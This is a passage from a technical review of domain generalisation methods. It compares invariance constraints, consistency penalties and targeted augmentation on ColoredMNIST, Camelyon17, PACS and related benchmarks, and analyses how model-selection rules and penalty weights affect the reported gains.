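Models that follow shape would score highest in the first two rows, but training with ERM on a single domain does not favor them. The rule therefore picks settings close to chance. After retraining on both domains, a good setting could reach about 73%, but one that barely trains stays near 50%. Early checkpoints are another likely source of near-chance models, since Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rule out early stopping only for the oracle.

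The error bars support this explanation. In the same release, IRM scores 23.1% on the −90% domain, with a standard error of 10.7 points over three repeats. Two repeats at 10% and one at about 49% would give these figures. IRM's score, the highest of any baseline on this reversed domain, may therefore come from two networks that relied on colour and one that performed at chance.

### Splitting up the thirty-point lead

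Robey and colleagues report that MBDG beats the best baseline on ColoredMNIST by 27.8 points on average, and ERM by 31.8. They selected all the models by leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, so the ERM baseline includes the two near-chance scores. The table compares MBDG with the same release of ERM under both selection rules.

| | +90% | +80% | −90% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBDG, leave-one-domain-out | 73.7% | 68.4% | 63.5% | 68.5% |
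| ERM, leave-one-domain-out | 50.0% | 50.1% | 10.0% | 36.7% |
| ERM, training-domain validation | 71.7% | 72.9% | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| MBDG's lead over ERM, leave-one-domain-out | 23.7 | 18.3 | 53.5 | 31.8 |
| MBDG's lead over ERM, training-domain validation | 2.0 | −4.5 | 53.5 | 17.0 |

Changing the selection rule only for ERM cuts the average lead over it from 31.8 points to 17.0. The two easier domains contribute 14.0 points of the original lead and slightly reduce the new one. ERM learns to read digits in those domains without an invariance constraint, so the original gap there is mostly due to cross-validation choosing poor settings for ERM.

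The last row compares models selected in different ways, and Robey and colleagues do not report MBDG under training-domain validation. The difference in selection matters less for the −90% column, so its 53.5-point gap is the informative result. When that domain is held out, a model that predicts from colour has an expected score of 85% under both selection rules and one that predicts from shape has 75%, so neither rule is more favourable to a method that ignores colour.

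Augmented ERM probably suffered from the same problem. It scored 72.0% on +90% but only 50.7% on +80%, where plain ERM reaches 72.9% under the other selection rule. Adding altered copies should not make a network worse at a task it can already do. In the two-bit model, augmented ERM trained on the +90% or −90% domain alone follows shape only if more than 37.5% of the copies change colour. Both cross-validation models face this threshold when +80% is held out, but when +90% is held out, one of them trains on the +80% domain, where about 17% is enough. A translator that changed colours too rarely could therefore lead cross-validation to select a near-chance setting when +80% is held out but not when +90% is.

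If augmented ERM had scored 73% on the +80% domain, MBDG's average lead over it would shrink from about 20 points to 13, but its lead on the reversed domain would still be 41 points.

A model can also raise its average by relying on colour. With training-domain validation, the best average in the later release is 56.2%, from adaptive risk minimisation (ARM), which adjusts its predictions to a batch of unlabelled test images. ARM scores 82.0% on +90%, above the limit for a model that ignores colour, but only 10.2% on −90%. Shahtalebi and colleagues' own method, SAND-mask, reduces updates to network weights when those updates differ between training domains. Under oracle selection it averages 62.3%, 4.5 points more than ERM, but most of this gain comes from +90%, where it scores 79.9%, and it scores only 31.6% on −90%. Shahtalebi and colleagues describe the result as a significant improvement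 on the state of the art, although IRM averages 67.7% in the same table.

### Why the constraint may have survived selection

If cross-validation favours models that rely on colour when −90% is the test domain, a likely explanation for MBDG's 63.5% is that few or none of its candidate settings allowed the model to rely on colour. Cross-validation would then have had few or no such models to select.

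The two-bit model supports this. Even at 0.01, the largest margin in the random search, the ideal constrained model follows shape once about 2.4% of the copies change colour, compared with about 6% at the default margin. Unless the translator hardly ever changed colours, every setting would have produced a model that decides by shape. The margin would then mainly affect the model's confidence, so selecting by cross-validation accuracy could do little harm.

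IRM's candidate models were more mixed, as its scores of 10.1% and 65.2% show. When the search includes weak penalties, some candidates follow colour, and the selection rule chooses those.

The same reasoning may explain part of the gap between MBDG and its fixed-penalty version, which scored 27.2% on −90%. If a tenth of the copies changed colour, the ideal model would still follow colour at weights below about 1.5. The search included such weights, and cross-validation would favour them. The fixed penalty might then have failed because of how the researchers chose its weight, even if the range included a suitable one. Publishing the −90% score for all 20 settings of each method would test this.

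Methods also differ greatly in their sensitivity to selection on Spirals, another synthetic dataset, which has 16 domains. Shahtalebi and colleagues tested ERM and AND-mask, an earlier method that updates a weight only when enough training domains agree on the direction. ERM scored 45.8% with training-domain validation and 94.2% with the oracle, while AND-mask scored 88.0% and 97.3%. But AND-mask has no such advantage on ColoredMNIST, where it scored 10.0% on the −90% domain with training-domain validation and 30.2% with the oracle. How well a method performs without the oracle therefore depends on how well it suits the dataset.

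With a constraint, an engineer could also select a model by discarding every one that exceeds the constraint's limit on held-back images and their altered copies, then choosing the most accurate of the rest. This needs no test data, but it works only if the copies change the spurious feature and the limit is tight enough. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention earlier work that selected models by a loss that included the method's own penalty. That is harder to apply when the penalty's weight is one of the settings being chosen, because losses with different weights are not on the same scale.

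### A 2026 method that passes training-domain validation

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, report 76.0% on the −90% domain with training-domain validation, the rule under which ERM and IRM score about 10%. Their method, Causal Robust Optimization (CRO), assumes that an unobserved cause U affects both the image and its label. For each domain, the prediction is then

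P(label | image) = sum over u of P(u | image) × P(label | image, u).

The first factor may differ between domains, but the second must stay the same. The training data determine only the combined prediction, so many pairs of factors fit the data equally well. These pairs can give different predictions in a new domain.

CRO searches these possibilities by altering the network's internal features instead of the images. It first trains the network with ordinary ERM and freezes everything except the final layer. It then repeats two steps:

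1. An adversary looks for a linear change to the features, called a representation transplant, that alters the first factor and preserves the second. It chooses the change that creates the hardest plausible test domain for the current classifier.
2. The learner adds this artificial domain to a growing collection and retrains the final layer to minimise the highest risk in the collection.

The process stops when that highest risk settles, which took at most 13 rounds on ColoredMNIST. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim prove that the result is optimal for the worst plausible domain if data are unlimited, optimisation is perfect and several structural assumptions hold. One of these assumptions is that every transplanted feature vector corresponds to a possible image in the unseen domain, which nobody can check in advance.

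The table compares CRO with the DomainBed scores that Jalaldoust and Bareinboim reproduce.

| Method | +90% | +80% | −90% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.7% | 72.9% | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| IRM | 72.5% | 73.3% | 10.2% | 52.0% |
| V-REx | 72.4% | 72.9% | 10.2% | 51.8% |
| CRO | 72.1% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 73.5% |

CRO's 22-point average lead over ERM comes entirely from the reversed domain. This comparison avoids the near-chance baselines that inflated MBDG's lead.

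However, the score of 76.0% is surprisingly high, because models that ignore colour have a ceiling of 75%. The standard error is 0.7 points, so chance could explain the excess, but other results suggest that the model still uses colour. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim plotted training-domain risk against test-domain risk for models saved during training. With −90% held out, many had a training-domain risk of 0.35 to 0.42 and a test-domain risk of 0.22 to 0.30. These figures appear to be error rates, since they match the reported accuracies. A model that used only shape would have an error of about 0.27 on both the training and test domains.

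A model that does worse than this on the training domains and better on the reversed domain probably treats colour as evidence for the opposite label. For example, a training-domain error of 38% and an accuracy of 76% on −90% would mean the model is right on about 59% of images whose colour agrees with the label and 78% of the rest. It would score about 61% on +90%. The adversary may have created domains with a reversed colour rule, and the learner may have overcorrected. The model does better on −90% as a result, but it is worse by the worst-case standard than a model that ignores colour.

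CRO's success under training-domain validation also depends on which models were candidates. The initial ERM network would have had a training-domain error of about 15%, so it would have beaten every model in that range if it had been a candidate. The number of hidden states allowed for U matters too. Test error stayed near 0.23 for up to 113 states but rose to about 0.9 at 128, where the model relied on colour. Training-domain validation would probably have selected such large values if the search had included them. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim used small to moderate values for their main results. Their theory gives a reason for this that doesn't depend on the test domain, since it allows at most 32 states with 128 features and two training domains.

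Training accuracy also predicts test accuracy poorly on photographs and drawings. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the saved models had training-domain risks of 0.02 to 0.05, but their test risks ranged from about 0.02 to 0.34. CRO averaged 84.6% accuracy on PACS, and ERM averaged 85.5%. On Office-Home, CRO averaged 69.3%, compared with 66.5% for ERM and 68.7% for CORAL.

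## What does enforcing invariance cost, and when is it a mistake?

On new images from the +90% and +80% domains, a model that follows colour scores 85%, and a model that reads every digit correctly but ignores colour scores 75%. Enforcing invariance therefore lowers accuracy by ten percentage points while the colour rule holds, so it is worthwhile only if the rule may change.

### How likely must a reversal be?

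Let p be the probability that the model will meet the −90% domain after training instead of the familiar mixture. A model that follows colour then has an expected accuracy of

85(1 − p) + 10p = 85 − 75p per cent,

and the model that ignores colour has 75% either way. The two are equal when p = 10/75, or about 13%. If a reversal is less likely than that, following colour is the better bet.

The threshold depends on how badly the rule can fail. If colour might become uninformative but never reverse, the colour model would fall to 50%, and the break-even probability would be 10/35, or 29%. It also depends on how well the invariant model works in practice. The IRM network of Arjovsky and colleagues scored 70.8% on the training domains and 66.9% on the reversed one, against 87.4% and 17.1% for ERM, which puts the break-even at 25%. (With the ideal 85% in place of ERM's training score, the figure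 is 22%.)

Average logarithmic loss gives a different break-even point. The ideal ERM model has a loss of 0.354 on familiar data and 1.38 on reversed data, while the shape-only model has a loss of 0.562 on both, so the two models perform equally well when about 20% of the data is reversed. On familiar data, colour improves the ERM model's confidence as well as its decisions, so ignoring colour does more harm under this measure.

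The training domains can't be used to estimate p, because colour correlates with the label in the same direction in both. The worst-case goal of domain generalisation avoids the problem by ignoring probabilities. Under this goal, the colour-blind model is better whenever a reversal is possible, even if the chance is one in a thousand. That is reasonable where a single failure would be disastrous, but it is a poor rule for someone who cares about average accuracy.

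### Relearning the colour rule in the new domain

An engineer who can collect unlabelled images from the new domain doesn't have to choose between following colour and ignoring it. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proposes using the stable feature to learn how the unstable one, here colour, relates to the label in that domain.

On ColoredMNIST, the arithmetic is simple. If colour agrees with the recorded label in a share a of the new images, it agrees with the digit's shape in a share

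0.75a + 0.25(1 − a) = 0.25 + 0.5a.

Measuring this share requires no labels. In the −90% domain it is 30%, which gives a = 10%. The model can then predict the opposite of the label associated with each colour in training and reach 90% accuracy, 15 points above the best possible without colour. A hundred unlabelled images would be enough to estimate a with a standard error of about nine points, which easily distinguishes 10% from 90%.

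The proposed algorithm does this with networks. It uses the shape-based predictions as provisional labels, trains a colour-based predictor on them, corrects for their known error rate, and combines the two predictors. The colour predictor has to be trained separately because, in joint training, shape would predict the provisional labels perfectly and colour would not improve the fit.

The paper proves that this leads to the best possible classifier for the new domain, given enough unlabelled data, even if the stable predictor is only slightly better than chance. The proof assumes the two features are independent once the label and domain are fixed, which holds for ColoredMNIST by construction but may not hold for a cow and its pasture. The method also still needs an invariance method to find the stable predictor it starts from.

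### When the alteration changes the label

A consistency constraint can also lower accuracy on every domain, familiar or not, if the altered copy of an input should have a different label. In the 6-and-9 test of Huang and colleagues, for example, rotating a digit by 180 degrees switches its label, so a model that gives both copies the same answer must get one wrong.

Suppose a model gives an upright 6 a probability q of being a 6. Requiring equal outputs would force it to give the same q to the inverted copy, whose label is now 9. The average loss on the pair is −½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = ½, so the best model that meets this requirement can only guess between the two labels. Requiring equal losses instead means that the probability of "6" for the original must match the probability of "9" for the copy, which a perfect classifier satisfies.

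In the test, augmented ERM did worse than plain ERM even on upright digits, while DAIR beat ERM at other large rotation angles too.

The engineer partly decides whether a half-turn changes the label. In another experiment with all ten digits, Huang and colleagues trained on digits lying on their sides, added copies at other angles with unchanged labels, and tested on upright digits. DAIR reached 86.6% accuracy, compared with 72.0% for augmented ERM. When the upright 6s that the DAIR model classified correctly were turned upside down, it still classified 93% of them as 6s. Handwritten 6s and inverted 9s evidently differ enough for a network to separate most of them.

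A more practical example from language is a dialogue system that books hotels, which has to keep track of what the user wants, including the hotel's name. Systems trained on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about places in Britain, tend to memorise the names. Huang and colleagues made copies of the training conversations with scrambled names, so that "cambridge" might become "bmcedrgia", and tested on conversations with American names. The correct output changes with the name, because the system has to repeat it.

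The table gives joint goal accuracy, the share of turns in which the system gets every detail right. The last column shows the share of correct answers that stay correct when the names change.

| Training method | Original names | Replaced names | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.548 | 0.484 | 0.821 |
| Augmented ERM | 0.592 | 0.531 | 0.835 |
| Equal outputs (KL penalty) | 0.512 | 0.405 | 0.830 |
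| Equal losses (DAIR) | 0.600 | 0.561 | 0.890 |

Forcing equal outputs trains the system to ignore the name it is supposed to copy. Matching the losses only requires it to copy "bmcedrgia" as reliably as "cambridge", which discourages memorising. The KL result probably overstates the harm from forcing equal outputs, because a KL penalty with a very small weight is almost the same as augmented ERM, so a well-tuned weight should have scored close to 0.531.

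Results were similar for questions about photographs edited to remove a relevant object, as in the zebra example. DAIR answered 49.8% correctly, augmented ERM 48.3% and the KL penalty 48.2%. The KL penalty hardly affected accuracy here but lowered consistency to 0.35, compared with 0.56 for augmented ERM and 0.72 for DAIR.

Requiring equal losses also assumes that the original and the copy are about equally difficult. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that altering an example may make it harder, in which case forcing the losses to match could lower overall performance.

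### Too much consistency

Even a suitable constraint can do damage if its weight is too high. Huang and colleagues also edited photographs to remove objects irrelevant to the question, so the answer should have stayed the same. The table shows accuracy on ordinary questions and the share of answers that changed after the edit.

| Method | Accuracy | Consistency | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
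| ERM | 64.2% | 94.6% | 8.6% |
| Augmented ERM | 64.7% | 95.4% | 7.5% |
| DAIR, λ = 1 | 64.8% | 96.1% | 6.3% |
| DAIR, λ = 2.68 | 62.5% | 96.6% | 5.2% |
| DAIR, λ = 10 | 57.7% | 97.7% | 3.9% |

Raising the consistency weight to about 1 improved consistency without lowering accuracy. Raising it to 10 prevented changes in another 2.4% of answers, bringing consistency to nearly 98%, but lowered accuracy by seven points. One possible reason is that a model can be perfectly consistent if it ignores the picture and answers from the question alone.

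Some of the damage from large weights is only slow training. On rotated digits, Huang and colleagues compared the same weights after 40 and 160 passes through the data:

| λ | Accuracy after 40 passes | Accuracy after 160 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 79.1% | 80.2% |
| 8.85 | 85.9% | 86.6% |
| 16.23 | 82.7% | 89.2% |
| 100 | 47.0% | 69.4% |

The best penalty weight moved from 8.85 to 16.23 with longer training, so an engineer who stops early will tend to choose too weak a penalty. At a weight of 100, the network was still 20 points behind after four times as much training. It is unclear from this experiment whether it would eventually have caught up or had settled on a poor solution. In a small logistic regression, convergence took about 81 steps at a weight of 0.5 and 803 at 10,000.

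Other damage would remain however long the training lasted. For copies that change the correct outcome, as a strong colour change might do to a photograph of fruit, Yang and colleagues put the lasting error of augmented ERM at C² or more, where C² is the average squared change in that outcome. With the best penalty weight, the excess error of consistency training in their linear model with N examples is at most

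σ²(d − k)/N + C × s × σ/√N,

where σ² is the noise variance, d the number of features, k the number of directions that the copies change, and s a factor that depends on the copies. The right weight lets the model's outputs differ by about as much as the true outcomes do. Demanding less difference than that removes real information.

In their simulated example, ten of 30 features determine the outcome, and the augmented copies add noise to 24 features, including four of those ten. A penalty weight of 3.2 worked best and beat augmented ERM. An unlimited weight would force the model to ignore those four features, adding about 4 to the squared error, compared with a noise variance of 0.01.

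The same pattern appeared on the small photographs of CIFAR-100. Augmented ERM scored 69.4%. Consistency training scored 68.6% at a weight of 1, 70.6% at 5, 70.5% at 10 and 68.7% at 20, so it was better only in the middle of the range. Yang and colleagues then applied more random transformations to each copy while keeping the weight at 10:

| Transformations per copy | Augmented ERM | Consistency training |
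|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.6% | 70.7% |
| 2 | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| 5 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 10 | 69.7% | 69.0% |

They attribute the loss at ten transformations to copies whose labels had effectively changed. Their theory suggests that a smaller weight might have reduced the loss.

Penalties that compare domains instead of copies also work best at moderate strength. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) varied the strength of such a penalty on C-MAPSS, a simulated jet-engine dataset, and found a U-shaped error curve. The error varied by 3.88 across the strengths tested, about four times its standard deviation across random seeds, but a broad range of middle values worked well.

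### Invariances that only some domains share

Cross-domain invariance can also discard a feature that is genuinely useful but works differently in different places. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, give the example

y = x₁ + c × x₂ + noise,

where c is +1 in some domains and −1 in others. A word that is friendly in one community and insulting in another behaves like x₂. IRM keeps only x₁, because no single coefficient for x₂ suits every domain. If the engineer first sorts the domains into two groups by the sign of c and applies IRM within each group, the model can use x₂ and still reject spurious features.

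If x₁, x₂ and the noise all have variance v, the squared error is 2v for the model that uses x₁ alone, v for the right group's model and 5v for the wrong group's model. Sorting therefore beats using x₁ alone on average only if the engineer has less than a 25% chance of choosing the wrong group for the new domain. Choraria and colleagues rely on outside information for this, since the computation needed to search for the right groups grows exponentially with the number of domains. They also concede that plain ERM would probably beat both methods in the simplified model behind their main theorem, which has no spurious features.

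Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, try to learn the groups from the data. Their argument starts from an objective that rewards features for carrying information about the label and penalises every pair of domains that can be told apart from the features once the label is known. Each new domain adds penalties and removes none, so the best achievable value can only stay the same or fall. That is correct, but it doesn't show that test accuracy must fall, because the lost information may be what the constraint is meant to remove, such as colour in ColoredMNIST.

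Nguyen and colleagues give an example with four domains, where the label is +1 or −1. In two of the domains, x₁ equals the label and x₂ is noise, and in the other two the roles are swapped. They argue that a representation invariant across all four domains must suppress at least one of the features, whereas using a separate representation for each pair can keep both.

The example is less favourable to their method than it looks. If the noise is also +1 or −1 with equal probability, the sum x₁ + x₂ has the same distribution in all four domains once the label is fixed. A model that uses this sum is always right when the features agree and right half the time when they differ, so it scores 75%. Separate models would score 100%, but only if it were known which pair of domains each input came from. The input doesn't reveal this, because every combination of x₁ and x₂ is equally common in every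 domain. A red 3 in ColoredMNIST presents the same difficulty.

MESSI passes each image through a shared network and then to six small networks called experts. A router sets each expert's weight using only the image. Training makes an expert's features similar across domains mainly for the classes and domains that the router sends to it.

To test it, they built domains from MNIST digits with the usual 25% label noise. Each domain had its own rotation, in steps of 45 degrees, and its own probability of flipping the colour, in steps of 0.1. They trained on 3 to 17 domains, keeping the total number of images fixed, and tested on upright digits whose colour was unrelated to the label. They compared it with CORAL, which matches feature statistics across all domains, and ran CORAL at several penalty weights.

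| Training domains | CORAL, weight 1 | CORAL, weight 500 | MESSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.8% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| 5 | 50.8% | 50.8% | 57.1% |
| 7 | 68.5% | 60.0% | 74.0% |
| 9 | 72.0% | 64.9% | 75.3% |
| 17 | 69.4% | 59.8% | 73.5% |

In this test, a model scores near 50% if it follows colour or gives every image the same label. With nine domains, MESSI reached the 75% ceiling. Accuracy at 17 domains was below its peak by 1.9 points with MESSI, 2.6 with the weakest CORAL penalty and 7.9 with the strongest. The larger drop at higher penalty weights is good evidence that forcing one invariance on many varied domains does harm.

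The evidence for MESSI itself is weaker. Its score fell only 0.7 points less than that of weakly penalised CORAL, and the experiment had no ERM baseline. The colour rule also never reversed at test time, so the result is little evidence about the −90% domain.

Nguyen and colleagues ran more closely controlled tests on PACS, a dataset of photographs and drawings. With the same experts, accuracy was 89.1% without alignment, 87.1% with alignment across all domains and 90.9% with MESSI. MESSI's accuracy fell to 89.0% without the extra terms that make the router decisive and spread images across the experts, so choosing where to align did not by itself beat training without alignment. In a separate sweep, accuracy rose from 89.2% without an invariance penalty to 91.7% at a penalty weight of 0.01, then fell to 16.1% at a weight of 10. The full method also took about six times as long to train as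 an ordinary mixture of experts with the same base network.

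## Does the advantage carry over beyond coloured digits?

On the reversed domain of ColoredMNIST, MBDG scored 41 points higher than augmented ERM using the same translator. The benchmark suits such methods because colour is its only spurious feature and can change without altering the digit. Hospitals, cameras and cities differ in many ways, and an engineer can imitate only some of those differences.

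### The 2021 results on real images

Robey and colleagues also tested MBDG on four collections of real images. Camelyon17 has about 400,000 small images of tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours in images from a hospital that supplied no training images. FMoW has about 500,000 satellite images from different years and regions, classified by land use. PACS has images in four visual styles, and VLCS combines four existing photograph collections.

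| Dataset | ERM | MBDG | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 73.3% | 94.8% | 21.5 |
| FMoW | 51.3% | 52.3% | 1.0 |
| PACS | 83.0% | 85.6% | 2.6 |
| VLCS | 77.2% | 77.9% | 0.7 |

Only the gain on Camelyon17 is large. Robey and colleagues took the ERM score for this dataset from the paper that introduced the benchmark, and used that paper's network and tuning procedure for MBDG. ERM's score on this dataset varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points, compared with 0.4 for MBDG.

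MBDG's gain over ERM on PACS comes entirely from sketches, where MBDG scored 85.2% and ERM 74.8%. The two methods are almost level on average over the other three styles. The selection rule also matters here. Robey and colleagues again used leave-one-domain-out selection, but with training-domain validation, ERM scored 85.5% in Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's comparison, almost the same as MBDG. On VLCS, MBDG did better than ERM on two of the four collections and worse on the other two. CORAL had a higher average than either, at 78.7%.

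The pattern may arise because MBDG helps most when its translator can reproduce the change between domains. Robey and colleagues attribute the Camelyon17 result to the translator's ability to vary colour and brightness, which account for much of the difference between hospitals' slides. A translator cannot easily turn the buildings of one region into those of another, which may be why MBDG gained so little on FMoW.

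One of their tests complicates this explanation. Five hand-written sets of alterations worked well in place of the translator, but one of them only rotated, sheared, shifted or partly masked the images, leaving the stain unchanged. Some of the gain may therefore come from a general steadying effect on an unstable network. The test also does not show whether a constraint is better than augmentation, because every version used the constraint.

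### Changing the stain without a constraint

Ordinary training on slides with altered stains closes most of the gap on Camelyon17. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, randomly varied the colours of the two dyes used on the slides and added no loss term to compare predictions. Their network reached 90.5% accuracy. The other methods they tested, including IRM, CORAL and several generic augmentations, reached at most 75.3%.

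Stain augmentation improves on the ERM score of 73.3% by 17.2 points, and MBDG improves on it by 21.5. The 4.3-point difference cannot be attributed to the constraint, because the two papers used different image alterations.

Gao and colleagues call an augmentation targeted if it randomises the spurious features that vary between domains but preserves the useful ones. Their example is iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from fixed cameras, each with its own background. The exact position of a tree is irrelevant to the species, but the habitat is useful because an elephant is more likely in a savanna than in a Guatemalan forest.

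They analyse this in a linear regression with D training domains and unlimited data from each. Let p be the number of features that vary between domains, and let V be the variance in the outcome that the useful ones among them can explain. The expected error in new domains, beyond that of the best possible model, is then

- with no augmentation, or with generic augmentation such as flips: at least V × (1 − D/p), if D is less than p
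- with augmentation that randomises every feature that varies between domains: exactly V, for any number of domains
- with targeted augmentation: an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D, once there are enough domains.

The simulation had 5 useful and 500 spurious features of this kind. With 50 domains, the formula gives an extra error of at least 90% of V without augmentation. Even unlimited images from those domains would not lower this error, because with so few domains some spurious features match the useful ones by chance.

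To test the theory on photographs, Gao and colleagues cut out the animals in iWildCam and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They measured performance by macro F1, which balances missed animals against false identifications and weights every species equally. The score rose from 30.2 to 34.7 with backgrounds from any camera, and to 36.5 with backgrounds only from cameras that had also recorded the same species. On birdsong recordings, it rose from 27.8 to 33.7 when they mixed in background sounds from all regions, and to 37.8 when they used only sounds from the bird's own region.

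An exact consistency constraint would make a badly chosen alteration more harmful, because pasting animals onto every background would then prevent the model from using habitat at all.

### Adding a penalty to the same altered images

*Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023) compares the two remedies more closely on real images. It covers five datasets and several penalties, including the familiar KL penalty on predictions and a new one called logit attribution matching (LAM).

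A network's score for a class is a weighted sum of its internal features. LAM compares how much each feature contributes to the score of the correct class in the original and in the copy. If f_u is the value of feature u and w_u is its weight for the correct class, the penalty is

sum over u of w_u² × (f_u(x) − f_u(x′))².

The table gives results with alterations designed for each dataset. ImageNet-9 and NICO test whether a model recognises objects against unfamiliar backgrounds. The iWildCam figures are macro F1 scores, and the others are accuracies in per cent.

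| Dataset | ERM | Augmented ERM | KL penalty | LAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 83.3 | 86.0 | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| NICO | 95.3 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 96.5 |
| PACS | 82.8 | 84.5 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| iWildCam | 30.2 | 36.5 | 40.3 | 41.2 |
| Camelyon17 | 65.2 | 90.5 | 92.8 | 93.5 |
| Average | 71.4 | 78.7 | 80.1 | 81.1 |

Augmentation provides three quarters of LAM's gain over ERM on average, and 25.3 of 28.3 points on Camelyon17. LAM's largest advantage over augmented ERM is 4.7 points and the KL penalty's is 3.8 points, both on iWildCam. These improvements are useful, but they are about a tenth the size of the gap on coloured digits.

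The gains are largest on iWildCam and Camelyon17, but the comparison is also least certain there. The augmented ERM scores for both datasets are identical to those of Gao and colleagues, so they may come from the earlier paper instead of new runs. If so, differences in training could account for part of the advantage. LAM also had a penalty weight, which the researchers tuned on a separate validation domain for these two datasets.

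With RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen generic alterations, augmented ERM averaged 76.6. The KL penalty raised this to 77.2, but three other established penalties lowered it to between 75.4 and 76.3. LAM reached 78.2.

One reason is that an altered copy may preserve only the main object. Suppose a photograph of a giraffe has a zebra in the background, and the copy shows the same giraffe against a different background. A penalty that compares all the predicted probabilities teaches the network to ignore the zebra, although zebra is another class it must recognise. LAM avoids this by comparing only the evidence for a giraffe. DAIR also depends only on the correct class.

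To test this explanation, the researchers added a small picture of another animal to the background of each iWildCam image. Augmented ERM then scored 28.2, the KL penalty 26.3 and LAM 29.8. Camelyon17 has only two classes, so this problem does not arise there. A penalty based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, did better than LAM on that dataset. It used hand-written stain changes and a fixed weight, and reached 94.8%, the same score as MBDG.

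Spectral decoupling, which does not compare pairs of images, did as well as LAM on Camelyon17, reaching 93.5% with the same altered slides. It penalises large class scores to discourage a network from depending too heavily on its dominant features. The last few percentage points on this dataset may therefore come from regularisation in general, rather than from consistency between an image and its copy.

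The experiments on ImageNet-9 provide better evidence for consistency itself. The copies showed the object on a black background, and the test images showed it on a random one. The researchers varied the share of training images that had a copy:

| Training images with a copy | Augmented ERM | LAM |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| 10% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| 20% | 86.1% | 88.6% |
| 50% | 87.4% | 89.7% |
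| 100% | 87.8% | 90.4% |

LAM with copies of only a twentieth of the images slightly outscored augmented ERM with copies of all of them. This fits the earlier arithmetic for coloured digits, in which a constraint needed far fewer changed copies than augmentation. Black backgrounds may have the same weakness as grey digits when used for augmentation alone.

Consistency was also less sensitive to badly made copies. When a weaker program cut out the objects, augmented ERM fell from 86.0% to 83.9%, barely above plain ERM, while LAM fell from 88.1% to 86.6%.

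*Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* also gives a theoretical reason for enforcing consistency. If a model has the lowest possible loss on the training domain and gives the same prediction whenever only irrelevant features change, it also has the lowest possible loss in any new domain whose relevant features all occurred in training. The theorem assumes that the label depends only on the relevant features. ColoredMNIST breaks this assumption, so no model can meet both conditions on that dataset. The assumption is much more plausible for tissue slides.

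### Pretrained networks and newer stain methods

Much of the gain on Camelyon17 also disappears when ERM starts from a pretrained network. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) used a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, and plain ERM reached 94.7%, almost exactly MBDG's score. They also used some data augmentation, so pretraining may not explain the whole improvement. Fifteen specialised algorithms trained from the same starting point scored between 91.2% and 95.5%.

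Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a larger network that had learned from images paired with captions. It reached 96.0% on the new hospital without stain augmentation and 97.1% with it, so the augmentation still helped, but only by about one point.

The advantage of consistency also appears smaller with CLIP. On iWildCam, LAM improved on augmentation by 4.7 points with a network pretrained on ImageNet, but by 1.3 and 1.6 points with two versions of CLIP. The CLIP experiments differed in fine-tuning method as well as network size.

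Stain augmentation has continued to improve for networks without such a start. Hong (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees*, trains on stain changes chosen to be difficult for the model. Statistics from several medical centres set a limit on how large the changes can be, so that they stay close to the variation among real laboratories. The results are averages over five random seeds, with standard deviations:

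| Method | Slide-level accuracy on Camelyon17 |
|---|---|
| ERM | 63.9% ± 11.3 |
| RandStainNA (random stain changes) | 85.2% ± 6.7 |
| HED-strong (strong random stain changes) | 88.4% ± 7.3 |
| Hong's adversarial stain changes | 93.9% ± 1.6 |

Replacing strong random changes with adversarial ones raised the average by 5.5 points, more than LAM added to stain augmentation in its own experiments, and sharply reduced the variation between runs. Well-chosen changes can therefore match much of what a constraint provides, including its stability. Hong's method also had the highest worst-group accuracy of the ten methods compared, at 84.9%.

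### New styles and reversed correlations

Ye and colleagues propose measures that separate the problem in Camelyon17 from the one in ColoredMNIST. Diversity shift, as in Camelyon17, occurs when irrelevant features, such as a particular stain, appear only in the training data or only in the test data. Correlation shift, as in ColoredMNIST, occurs when the same irrelevant features appear in both but their relation to the label changes.

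Let p and q be the training and test distributions, z the value of an irrelevant feature and y the label. The two measures are

diversity shift = ½ × sum of |p(z) − q(z)|, over values of z that occur in only one distribution

correlation shift = ½ × sum of √(p(z)q(z)) × (sum over y of |p(y given z) − q(y given z)|), over values of z that occur in both.

For continuous features, integrals replace the sums over z. Both measures lie between 0 and 1.

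Let z be the colour in the +90% and −90% domains of ColoredMNIST. Both domains contain equal shares of red and green, so diversity shift is zero. A red digit has label 1 with probability 0.9 in one domain and 0.1 in the other. The probability of each label therefore differs by 0.8 between the domains, and the two differences add up to 1.6. The total is the same for green, so correlation shift is ½ × 1.6 = 0.8.

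Nobody can list the irrelevant features in real images, so Ye and colleagues trained a network to tell the training data from the test data, given both image and label. They then estimated correlation shift and diversity shift from the network's internal features. For the two coloured domains, correlation shift was 0.67 and diversity shift was zero. When they kept the colour rule the same but made the test digits blue, correlation shift was zero and diversity shift was 0.93.

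By these measures, diversity shift dominates in PACS, Office-Home, Camelyon17 and Terra Incognita, another set of wildlife photographs. Correlation shift dominates in ColoredMNIST, NICO and a modified version of CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits. Real datasets can contain both kinds of shift. For example, Gao and colleagues note that stain colour is also spuriously correlated with the tumour label in the Camelyon17 training set.

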